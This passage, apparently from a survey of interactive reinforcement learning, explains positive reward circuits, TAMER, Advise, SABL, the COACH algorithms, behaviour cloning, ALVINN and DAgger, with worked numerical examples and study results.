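Making the task continuing also helps. Suppose that reaching the dock returns the robot to a start two steps away, and the run goes on. A robot that keeps docking only ever moves towards the dock, so it earns 2 on every move. The total is 2/(1 − γ), or 20 at γ = 0.9, which easily beats shuttling:

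| γ | Finish, episodic task | Shuttle forever | Keep finishing, continuing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.78 | 6.67 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4.21 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 49.2 | 200 |

A teacher's general generosity doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, because adding a constant c to every score raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ). In an episodic task, adding a positive c favours policies that take longer to finish. If the teacher gave 0 and −3 instead of 2 and −1, shuttling would be worth −15.8 at γ = 0.9, and the robot would dock in either version of the task.

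The example assumes that the teacher keeps praising a step even after the robot has undone it many times. A real teacher might stop, since people may judge a step based partly on the agent's past behaviour. The size of the problem in practice therefore depends on how people respond.

### Real teachers and far-sighted agents

Researchers had mostly avoided the problem before anyone described it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that earlier systems had discounted human reward unusually heavily. With programmed rewards, γ is rarely below 0.9, but it was 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie. Both values are below 0.82, the threshold above which the problem appears in the corridor example. A system that trained the controller of an artificial limb used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted about 13% as much as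 an immediate one.

Knox and Stone then tested higher discount factors. They took the models of human feedback that 19 Mountain Car teachers had produced with TAMER, and used each one as the reward for a new agent at 15 discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top of the hill within the 400-step limit. The same happened with 18 of the models at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 agents, and all five drove in circuits. All 19 models predicted more praise per attempt for the γ = 1 agent than for the myopic one, even though the γ = 1 agent drove worse.

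Those teachers had trained a myopic agent, though, and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead. To test this, Knox and Stone needed an agent that could plan while a person was still teaching it. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns a model Ĥ of the teacher's feedback as TAMER does, then uses the model as a reward and applies a standard planning method called value iteration. The agent has a map that shows where each move leads. For every state s it stores a value V(s), an estimate of the best return available from there, and it keeps recalculating

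V(s) = the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a,

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. In the experiments it recalculated all 30 states about 40 times per move, so its plans kept up with the teacher's latest feedback.

Knox and Stone recruited teachers online to train a simulated robot frog to find water in a small maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. They randomly assigned each teacher an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, and training stopped after the frog had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. In the episodic version, which had 42 teachers, success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily have been. In every group, the agents that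 never found the water had received a higher ratio of praise to blame than the agents that did.

The teachers did adapt. All ten who taught a myopic agent gave more praise than blame, while most who taught agents with γ at 0.99 or above gave more blame. One teacher in the γ = 0.9 group said that only the punishment key seemed to work. But adapting rarely removed the problem. In 35 of the 42 cases, the final model of the teacher's feedback still contained at least one positive circuit.

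### What an agent gains by looking ahead

Knox and Stone then repeated the experiment with 107 teachers and one change. When the frog reached the water, it went back to the start, but the agent treated this as another move in a task that never ended. Agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the γ = 0.99 group had the highest share that reached the water all five times. More praise was no longer associated with failure. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* presents this as the first known case of an agent successfully learning from human reward while giving substantial weight to the future.

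The myopic agents did about as well on the original task, but looking ahead helped when Knox and Stone changed the starting position after training. They started each agent that had learned to reach the water five times from ten different squares off the best route. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water from all ten squares within 100 moves, and agents with lower discount factors did so less often. Practice could explain some of this difference, because agents with different discount factors may have visited these squares more or less often during training.

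A harder test blocked the best route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9, one of 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. The agents with γ = 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the goal was, as well as which moves the teacher liked. More than half of them still failed, probably because much of the feedback was about individual moves. Praising each correct step shows the agent a route, but the agent can work out where the goal is only if the feedback also makes the goal stand out.

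### When the agent plans only for nearby states

VI-TAMER can update every state because the maze has only 30. In a larger task, the agent has to concentrate on the states it could soon reach, as many common reinforcement-learning algorithms do. Knox and Stone built a version that simulated journeys of up to 40 moves from the agent's current square and updated only the states along the way. In the continuing maze with γ = 0.99, the median agent using this version first found the water after 250 moves, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

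Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again the cause. All values start at zero. The teacher's praise raises the values of squares near the agent, while distant squares stay at zero because the agent rarely updates them. The agent therefore keeps returning to the familiar, higher-valued squares, where it collects more praise. The teacher cannot reward good moves near the water because the agent never gets there. Giving unvisited squares a high initial value would push the agent to explore, but Knox and Stone expect that too much exploration would frustrate teachers, since the agent would act against their feedback for a long time.

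In an episodic maze, a teacher could avoid positive circuits by punishing every action, so that the agent hurries to end the episode. This only works if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal, so that a constantly punished agent would do best to jump in. With 59 new teachers and γ = 0.99, VI-TAMER in the continuing version again did best.

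In the episodic version with the pit, the agent that updated only nearby states reached the water ten times more often than VI-TAMER (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone think that agent's weaker planning made it less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, a better planner can make the result worse when the agent is maximising the wrong thing.

Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for practical use, because most real tasks are too large for an agent to keep recalculating the value of every state. But a myopic agent learns which moves to make and not the goal they are meant to reach, so the teacher has more work to do. If something blocks the agent's route, someone has to teach it a new one.

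## Do people judge the action or the improvement?

TAMER learns to predict one score for each action in each state. This works best if a teacher always scores the same move the same way, but a teacher might call a move good either because it is right or because it is better than what the agent usually does. A teacher who judges improvement might praise a clumsy move early in training and criticise the same move once the agent has learned better. An algorithm designed for feedback on whether the action is right would then learn the wrong lesson, even though the feedback was sincere.

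### Counting praise and blame

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, take "good" to mean that the action is right. In their method, Advise, the teacher labels actions "right" or "wrong", and the agent treats each label as imperfect evidence of which action is optimal. The teacher's consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

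P(the action is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. Each "right" multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. With C = 0.8 the factor is 4, so Δ = 2 gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. With C = 0.55, the agent would need Δ = 14 to reach the same probability.

The full method also assumes that each state has only one optimal action, so praise for one action counts against the others. If the corridor robot has Δ = 2 for moving towards the dock and Δ = −1 for moving away, the probability that moving towards the dock is optimal rises to 0.985.

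Advise also learns from the task reward. For each action, it multiplies the probability based on the labels by the probability based on the agent's own experience, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If experience gives moving away a probability of 0.6 and moving towards the dock 0.4, while the labels give them 0.06 and 0.94, the robot moves towards the dock with probability 0.91. The labels never become part of the reward, so the agent can't earn reward by going in circles to collect praise.

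Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored results on a scale where 0 matches an agent with no teacher and 1 is the maximum possible. With perfect labels, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, while the best of three methods that convert feedback into numerical rewards scored 0.58. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well as an agent with no teacher (−0.01), while the other methods scored between −0.33 and −2.87. The comparison somewhat favours Advise, because it was given the true value of C while the other methods kept settings chosen for perfect labels.

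In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues then collected labels from 26 people who judged recorded Pac-Man games. On one board, agents averaged 426 points per game without a teacher, 444 with labels from a program and 462 with labels from people. The program marked every departure from one winning strategy as wrong, while people also approved of other ways to win.

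Newer work on robots drops the assumption of a single right action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) uses a person's correction to define a set of acceptable actions and trains the policy to favour all of them. The paper treats copying the person's exact action as the special case in which the set has one member. A larger set makes the policy less sensitive to an imprecise correction.

### Learning from silence

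The Advise algorithm ignores silence, but some teachers say nothing because an action was wrong. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) sorted 227 participants by how they responded to an agent's actions. The largest group, 125 people, usually praised right actions and stayed silent after wrong ones. Another 93 usually responded to both, six usually responded only to wrong actions, and three rarely responded at all.

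Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), models these habits. Let μ⁺ be the probability that a teacher stays silent after an action they consider right, μ⁻ the same for an action they consider wrong, and ε the probability that they misjudge an action. Then

P(silence after a right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

For a teacher who mostly praises, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the probability of silence is 0.18 after a right action and 0.82 after a wrong one. If the action had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, silence lowers that chance to 18%. When μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, the agent learns nothing from silence.

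An agent usually doesn't know its teacher's habits in advance, so a second version, I-SABL, infers them from situations where the right action has already become clear. If the teacher praised that action but said nothing about the alternatives, silence elsewhere probably means "wrong".

In online studies, people taught an animated dog to chase rats from a field. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for an algorithm similar to TAMER and 19% for one similar to Cobot's. This version of SABL assumed that μ⁺ and μ⁻ were equal, so its advantage did not come from learning from silence. The second study was a better test of that. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of its sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Most of these participants were amateur dog trainers, who were especially likely to use praise alone.

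Cederborg and colleagues found the opposite meaning of silence more useful. Their teachers were silent 30% of the time, and the agents learned fastest when they treated silence as "good". This held even when the researchers had told teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded moves were better than random play, so an agent could benefit just from copying them. Labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every one "bad". The two results don't establish a general meaning for silence, and inferring what each teacher means by it is safer than assuming the same meaning for all of them.

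### The same step from three dogs

The clearest evidence that people judge improvement comes from a virtual-dog experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). Teachers were already known to give less feedback as an agent learns, but this could be because they get tired. To control for this, the experiment compared feedback on an identical step at the same point in the session.

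Online participants trained a dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed them each kind of behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50, the harshest punishment, and 50, the highest reward.

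The dog was not really learning. It behaved in one of the three ways for two runs, depending on the participant's group, and then took the detour in the third. The mean score for the first step of that third run was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The "bad" group's scores differed significantly from those of each other group (p < 0.01), but the other two groups did not differ significantly from each other. This is strong evidence that previous behaviour can change the sign of people's feedback, at least in a short task where they had been told how well the dog performed.

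### Better than usual, in numbers

Reinforcement learning already has a measure of how much an action improves on the agent's usual behaviour, called the *advantage function*. For a policy π,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π. V^π(s) is the expected return if it follows π from state s onward, so it is the average of the Q values in s, weighted by how often the agent takes each action there.

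Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10 points. These values are made up, but they show what the advantage function predicts:

| Dog's usual route | Value of usual route | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The function correctly predicts praise after bad behaviour and blame after good behaviour. It does not predict blame for a dog that repeats its usual detour. Participants may have been punishing the lack of progress, or comparing the dog's route with the best one once they knew the dog could avoid the green squares.

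The advantage function also fits the way animal trainers shape behaviour, because a mediocre action has a positive advantage for a poor agent and a negative one for a good agent. Praise for the best action fades to zero as the agent comes to choose it every time, so the teacher can gradually stop giving feedback.

### How COACH works

MacGlashan and colleagues used this idea in COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the *actor* is the policy and the *critic* is a learned estimate of future reward. The critic measures how much better or worse each step turned out than expected, and this error equals the advantage on average. If human feedback also resembles the advantage, a person can replace the critic.

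COACH therefore changes the policy directly, without first learning to predict the teacher. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here Δθ is the change in θ, π(s, a) is the probability of choosing the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes it more likely, and α is the learning rate. "Good" moves θ in that direction and "bad" moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for the agent trying some actions more often than others.

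Suppose a single number controls the corridor robot's preference for moving towards the dock, and a standard formula turns it into a probability. If the probability is 0.5 and α = 1, one "good" raises it to 0.62.

COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback equals Q^π(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for every action in the state. The advantage meets this condition. So does uniformly harsher feedback, so the unexpected blame in the dog experiment might do no harm. But the experiment measured responses to only one action, so it can't show whether people would have been equally harsh about the others. Teachers also can't see the agent's probabilities and have to estimate its policy from what it does.

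For fast robots, COACH applies feedback to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for the teacher's reaction time. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions, so that feedback also affects earlier ones. The trace shrinks by a factor λ at each step, and the teacher can choose between traces that fade at different speeds.

### Five tricks for a TurtleBot

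MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers trained it with a game controller that could send −1, +1 or +4. The system applied feedback to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. For −1 and +1, λ was 0.95, so an action from one second before that counted about a fifth as much. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so actions from a minute earlier kept more than 80% of their weight.

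The robot learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three were simple responses to a pink ball, such as following it. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, and separately taught it to do the same with a cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave feedback of +4 for the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to lure it.

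TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the other two, and it tended to forget earlier behaviours while learning new ones. To find out why, the researchers trained the robot to stay still whenever the ball was present and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay still by giving a rapid burst of rewards, which added up to a high score. When the robot later saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

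This happened because TAMER treats feedback as a score to predict. Suppose it predicts 3.2 for staying and 3 for moving forward, and each update corrects a tenth of the error. A single reward of 1 for staying lowers that prediction to 2.98, so moving forward now has the higher predicted score. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

TAMER could therefore unlearn an established behaviour if the teacher praises it less strongly, but not if the teacher falls silent, because TAMER ignores silence. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how each algorithm interprets feedback, since COACH's success with the lure depended on its long trace, which TAMER lacked. The trials used a single expert trainer, so they provide little evidence about how other people would do.

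### When COACH learns the wrong policy

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined how COACH performs with different kinds of feedback. COACH should converge on a good policy if the feedback matches the advantage. But if the teacher reports the immediate reward of each action, or gives 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, COACH can learn a poor policy.

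COACH ignores the discount factor γ. In one example, an agent can go left for 4 points and then 10, or right for 10 points and then none. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ and going right is worth 10, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when the teacher cares much more about immediate reward.

Shah and colleagues' fix, episodic COACH (E-COACH), multiplies feedback by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and stops the eligibility trace from fading. They prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, provided the teacher is consistent. In a simulated grid world, E-COACH did well with all three, while TAMER struggled when the feedback was immediate reward or advantage.

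The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that a correct agent keeps receiving a reward of 1 forever. If praise stops when the episode ends, positive circuits can still form. E-COACH also depends on regular restarts, because it gives less weight to feedback that comes later in an episode. With γ = 0.9, feedback at step 100 counts less than 0.003% as much as feedback at the start. A robot that ran all night as one long episode would soon learn almost nothing from its teacher.

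### Deep COACH and the stubborn agent

COACH has another weakness, which *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) predicted from the form of the update. Feedback barely changes a policy that already gives one action a probability close to 1. If the corridor robot moves away from the dock with probability 0.99, one "bad" at the same learning rate lowers this only to 0.9899. The TurtleBot trials used a variant that communicated action preferences faster by adjusting them directly.

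Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, saw the problem when they trained agents from screen images in Minecraft. The original COACH sometimes kept repeating one action no matter how much feedback it received. Their version, Deep COACH, adds a strong incentive to keep the action probabilities close together, so that a few feedback signals can change which action is most probable. The agent always takes the most probable action, because random choices would make its behavior hard for a teacher to judge.

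Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH uses a neural network that learns to compress images before training. It also stores up to ten steps leading to each piece of feedback and reuses them in later updates. Its agents learned to walk to a gold block, and to patrol the edge of a room, in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it often stopped while patrolling and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned.

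Deep COACH's trainers were two of the researchers, and they slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed. In the gold-block task, most of their feedback was negative, whereas other teachers typically give generous praise. The results therefore show what Deep COACH can do with experts. Reusing feedback also fits poorly with the idea that people judge improvement, because a move that was better than usual ten minutes ago may be worse than usual now. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take the action, but it can't update the teacher's opinion of that action.

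### Feedback as communication

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) offer another account, in which people use reward and punishment as signs for the learner to interpret. Parents who give a toddler a sweet for using the toilet may want the child to conclude that using the toilet is correct, not just that it earns sweets.

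Positive circuits make this testable. Someone who expects a dog to maximise treats should avoid rewards that make pacing up and down the path worthwhile, or change them once the pacing starts, but someone using treats to signal which steps are correct has no reason to worry about this. In three sets of experiments, people judged isolated actions, taught a dog programmed to improve, and trained learning algorithms that interpreted feedback in different ways. They showed a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), an earlier paper from the same project, reached the same conclusion in two experiments.

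The learner in this account is close to Advise and SABL, since it infers which target policy would best explain the teacher's feedback. The account is a rival to the advantage function as an exact description of how people give feedback. Most of the feedback models in Knox and Stone's episodic maze contained positive circuits, which true advantages never create unless the task reward already contains one. For example, with γ = 1 and a task reward of −1 per move, the advantage of moving from s to s′ is −1 + V(s′) − V(s). On a round trip between two squares, the V terms cancel, as potentials do in safe reward shaping, and the total is −2.

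The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a teacher might use praise to mean "better" rather than "right". Such a teacher could praise a mediocre step from a dog that performs badly without working out how much praise the dog could collect by repeating it.

Later evidence has not settled whether people usually judge the action or the improvement. The inconsistent scores that Ji and Chen found are consistent with people judging improvement, but they do not prove it, and Ji and Chen's method avoids the question by comparing only nearby moments. If a teacher does judge improvement, the feedback signal changes as the agent progresses. Bahrpeyma's 2026 review of adaptive rewards lists the relationship between how fast a signal changes and how stably the agent learns as unresolved.

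## Why are recorded demonstrations not enough?

A demonstration gives the agent the action itself, which avoids the question of what "good" means. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the teacher's recorded action from the state. The teacher doesn't need to be there when the agent starts to act. But the recordings only cover situations the teacher got into, and a skilled teacher rarely gets into the trouble that a half-trained agent does.

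### A van that learned to steer

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University faced this problem with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. ALVINN turned a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels into a steering direction. To train it, a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to predict the driver's steering.

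Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network trained on a person's driving gets no examples of how to return from the edge of the road, because the driver keeps to the middle. A long run of similar images from a straight stretch of road can also make the network lose its ability to take bends.

Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. A geometric rule then calculated the steering that would bring the van back to where the driver was heading. The program also kept a varied stock of 200 examples so that bends stayed in the training data. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau writes that the program discarded some of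 the stock at random to remove the driver's occasional steering mistakes.

The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on a dirt track, a bicycle path and a two-lane highway. It still had trouble on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. When the van drove the other way, it swerved from side to side, because the network had learned to rely on the ditch more than on the road.

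Software used geometry to generate the examples of recovery, so the driver did not have to demonstrate them. This works for steering because software can easily shift a picture of a road and calculate the right response. Generating such examples is much harder for a robot that has just knocked over a stack of boxes.

### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the policy's extra cost compared with the teacher's is at most

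εT².

One factor of T appears because the agent can make a mistake at any of T steps. The other appears because that mistake can put it in a situation the teacher never encountered, where it may get every remaining step wrong.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is as bad as getting every step wrong. The result is less severe in a simple case where a robot errs with probability 0.01 per step and never recovers from its first mistake. On average, it spends about 37 steps off course in a 100-step task, but only about half a step in a 10-step task. Making the task ten times longer therefore increases the expected number of steps off course about 70 times. A robot that recovered at once from each mistake would average one step off course in 100.

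The ability to recover is therefore central to the theory. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the corridor, a step the wrong way costs two extra moves, so u = 2. If the robot falls down the stairs, it may lose the rest of the run, and u can be as large as T. For a policy that errs with probability ε in the states it reaches by itself, the extra cost is at most

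uεT.

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, this is 1 instead of 100. But the agent needs training examples from those states to get a low error rate in them.

### The DAgger loop

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect such examples. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

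1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the agent trains on the recording.
2. The agent acts, and a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The teacher labels each of those states with the right action.
4. The agent retrains on all the data so far, including the original demonstrations.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that does best in tests.

If a cloned driver drifts to the edge of the road, the teacher labels the images from there with the steering that leads back. The next policy gets past that point but makes mistakes elsewhere, and the teacher labels those images too. In early rounds the teacher can also control some of the steps, so that a very poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

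Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of about uεT plus a constant, where ε is the error of the best single policy on all the collected data. The proof assumes a teacher who can label any state and a type of training objective that suits simple models better than deep networks. The collected data includes the states that follow the agent's mistakes, and those states may be harder to learn. The comparison of 100 with 1 therefore holds only if the agent learns to recover as accurately as it learns the ordinary task.

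In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert supplied the steering on a track that floats in space. The cloned policy kept falling off the track, and more demonstration laps didn't help because the laps were all so similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got Mario stuck right up against one, a position the planner had never been in. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get free, and Mario covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long. DAgger helped less in a handwriting test, where a program read words letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. It raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The smaller gain fits the theory, since a wrong letter changes only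 a small part of the next input.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of labelling the agent's own states from the effect of having more labels. A robot policy trained to retrieve objects from clutter succeeded 66.7% of the time with 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, and 87.8% of the time with the same number of labels collected by DAgger. With 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs, it still succeeded only 78.8% of the time. The teacher was almost certainly a program, given the number of labels, so the result shows what DAgger can do when labels are accurate and require no human effort.

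### When cloning is good enough, and when it is worse

The εT² bound describes the worst case, and some clones do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the gap between the clone's performance and the teacher's grows at most in proportion to T under certain conditions. The teacher must always act the same way in the same state. The agent must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly, apply one policy at every step, and train with *log loss*, which penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the teacher's action.

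The older analysis multiplies the average error per step by the damage one error can do. Foster and colleagues instead bound how much whole runs differ from the expert's. Under their conditions, and without further assumptions about the policy, DAgger cannot do better than cloning with the same number of runs. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, cloned policies didn't fall further behind the expert as the task got longer.

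Foster and colleagues count complete runs, and this choice matters. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states instead, and proves that interactive labelling can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. A human teacher's effort probably falls somewhere between the two measures, since someone who labels ten states may have to watch the whole run to understand them.

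Robots have a further difficulty because many of their actions are continuous. A policy that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the teacher exactly, but one that sets a steering angle is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot's motion would stabilize by itself after a small disturbance.

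Some common techniques in robot learning help, such as carrying out several predicted actions in a row before taking a new observation, or using a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions from random noise. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are varied enough, and ALVINN's shifted images added variety artificially. But in some unstable systems, where small disturbances grow, no algorithm can avoid exponential error from a narrow set of recordings alone.

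### Naming the right action without taking it

DAgger solves the agent's problem but makes the teacher's job harder. A driver labeling for DAgger turns a disconnected wheel while the agent steers. Without feeling the van respond, the driver can't adjust and has to guess how sharp a turn would have been right. The agent is also in control while it makes its mistakes. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that this can be a safety risk with real robots. The teacher can label a recording afterwards instead, but that takes extra time and comes too late to prevent an accident.

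Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested whether people can do this job well. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object at least 10 centimetres clear of three others. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then taught the robot in two ways, in varying order. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched 40 of the robot's own runs on video at half speed and used a mouse to mark what it should have done.

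The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with DAgger about 40%. To find out why, Laskey and colleagues asked five of the students to demonstrate the task again and then reproduce their own movements in the labelling program. The correlation between the students' movements and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it, so the labels were evidently a poor record of what the students would have done at the controls.

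Besides bad labels, the difficulty of the movements may be part of the explanation. The robot's own runs took it into places where it had to back up or change direction quickly, which is harder to learn than a simple push. In a simulated grid world with a perfect programmed teacher, DAgger beat demonstrations when the agent used a simple linear model, but the advantage disappeared with a more flexible one. Laskey and colleagues also built a case in which DAgger did worse than demonstrations even with a perfect teacher. The demonstrations never entered a region where the agent was four times as heavy. Under DAgger the agent did enter it, and its linear policy couldn't handle both regions.

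This was a pilot study with one task and two rounds of labelling. Labelling a half-speed video with a mouse also differs from using a game controller in ways unrelated to DAgger, so a better labelling program might have narrowed the gap. The expert in Super Tux Kart had labelled well enough, but that task only required steering.

Another approach is to correct the labels. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, assume that each person makes consistent errors, such as turning too sharply or too late. They had 34 people label 12 recorded drives in a simulator, where a planning program could calculate the correct labels. A neural network learned each person's habits and adjusted their labels to compensate, which improved the labels by 63%. The method needs some tasks with known correct labels, and better labels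 don't guarantee that the trained agent will drive better.

DAgger's advantage seems to hold when human teachers can take control, as HG-DAgger and its successors allow. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) uses a method that returns the robot to a moment just before a failure and lets the operator drive the recovery. After both 250 and 300 training episodes, policies trained this way did better across four tasks than policies trained on as many ordinary demonstration episodes. However, the comparison is based on the number of episodes, not the operator's time.

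*Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports a larger gain on folding a box and hanging up a jacket, where two rounds of human correction raised average progress through the task from 6.82% to 79.77%. Some of this gain may have come simply from adding data recorded on the robot, since people performed the initial demonstrations without it.

### "Further left"

A teacher who can't name the exact steering angle can often see that the robot should turn further left. *An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback* (Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2019) presents COACH ("COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), a method that learns from such corrections. It is unrelated to MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH, which learns from praise and blame. Like DAgger, Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's COACH teaches the agent in the states it actually reaches, but the teacher only has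 to give the direction of a correction, not the exact action. People who couldn't operate an agent well themselves could still train it to perform well.

For each part of the action, the teacher sends +1 for "more", −1 for "less", or nothing. The agent has to work out how much to change. As *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) explains, it keeps a running estimate, H, of the corrections it has received in similar states, and multiplies a fixed maximum change by the size of H. Suppose the maximum is 10 degrees, H starts at 0, and each correction moves H halfway towards the new signal:

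| Correction | New value of H | Change in steering |
|---|---|---|
| Further left (+1) | 0.5 | 5° left |
| Further left (+1) | 0.75 | 7.5° left |
| Further right (−1) | −0.125 | 1.25° right |

Repeated corrections in one direction suggest that the agent is far off, so the changes get bigger. A reversal suggests that it has just overshot, so the next change is small.

*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to deep networks. Deep networks usually reuse old data, which can undo later corrections. If the robot steers at 10 degrees and the teacher asks for more, the robot might store 15 degrees as its target. Later corrections may bring it to the right angle of 20, but reusing the old example pulls it back towards 15. According to *From Action Labels to Sets*, the deep version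 avoids this by learning mainly from recent corrections, which makes it fit recent experience too closely. A later variant learns to predict the teacher's correction from the state and the robot's current action.

*CueLearner* uses a similar prediction model to replace the teacher for part of the training. The model outputs a small change to an action, then a further change to the result, and repeats this until the changes become negligible. The adjusted actions can differ from the ones the teacher originally judged, so the researchers use a DAgger-style loop to collect new corrections for them when adapting an existing policy.

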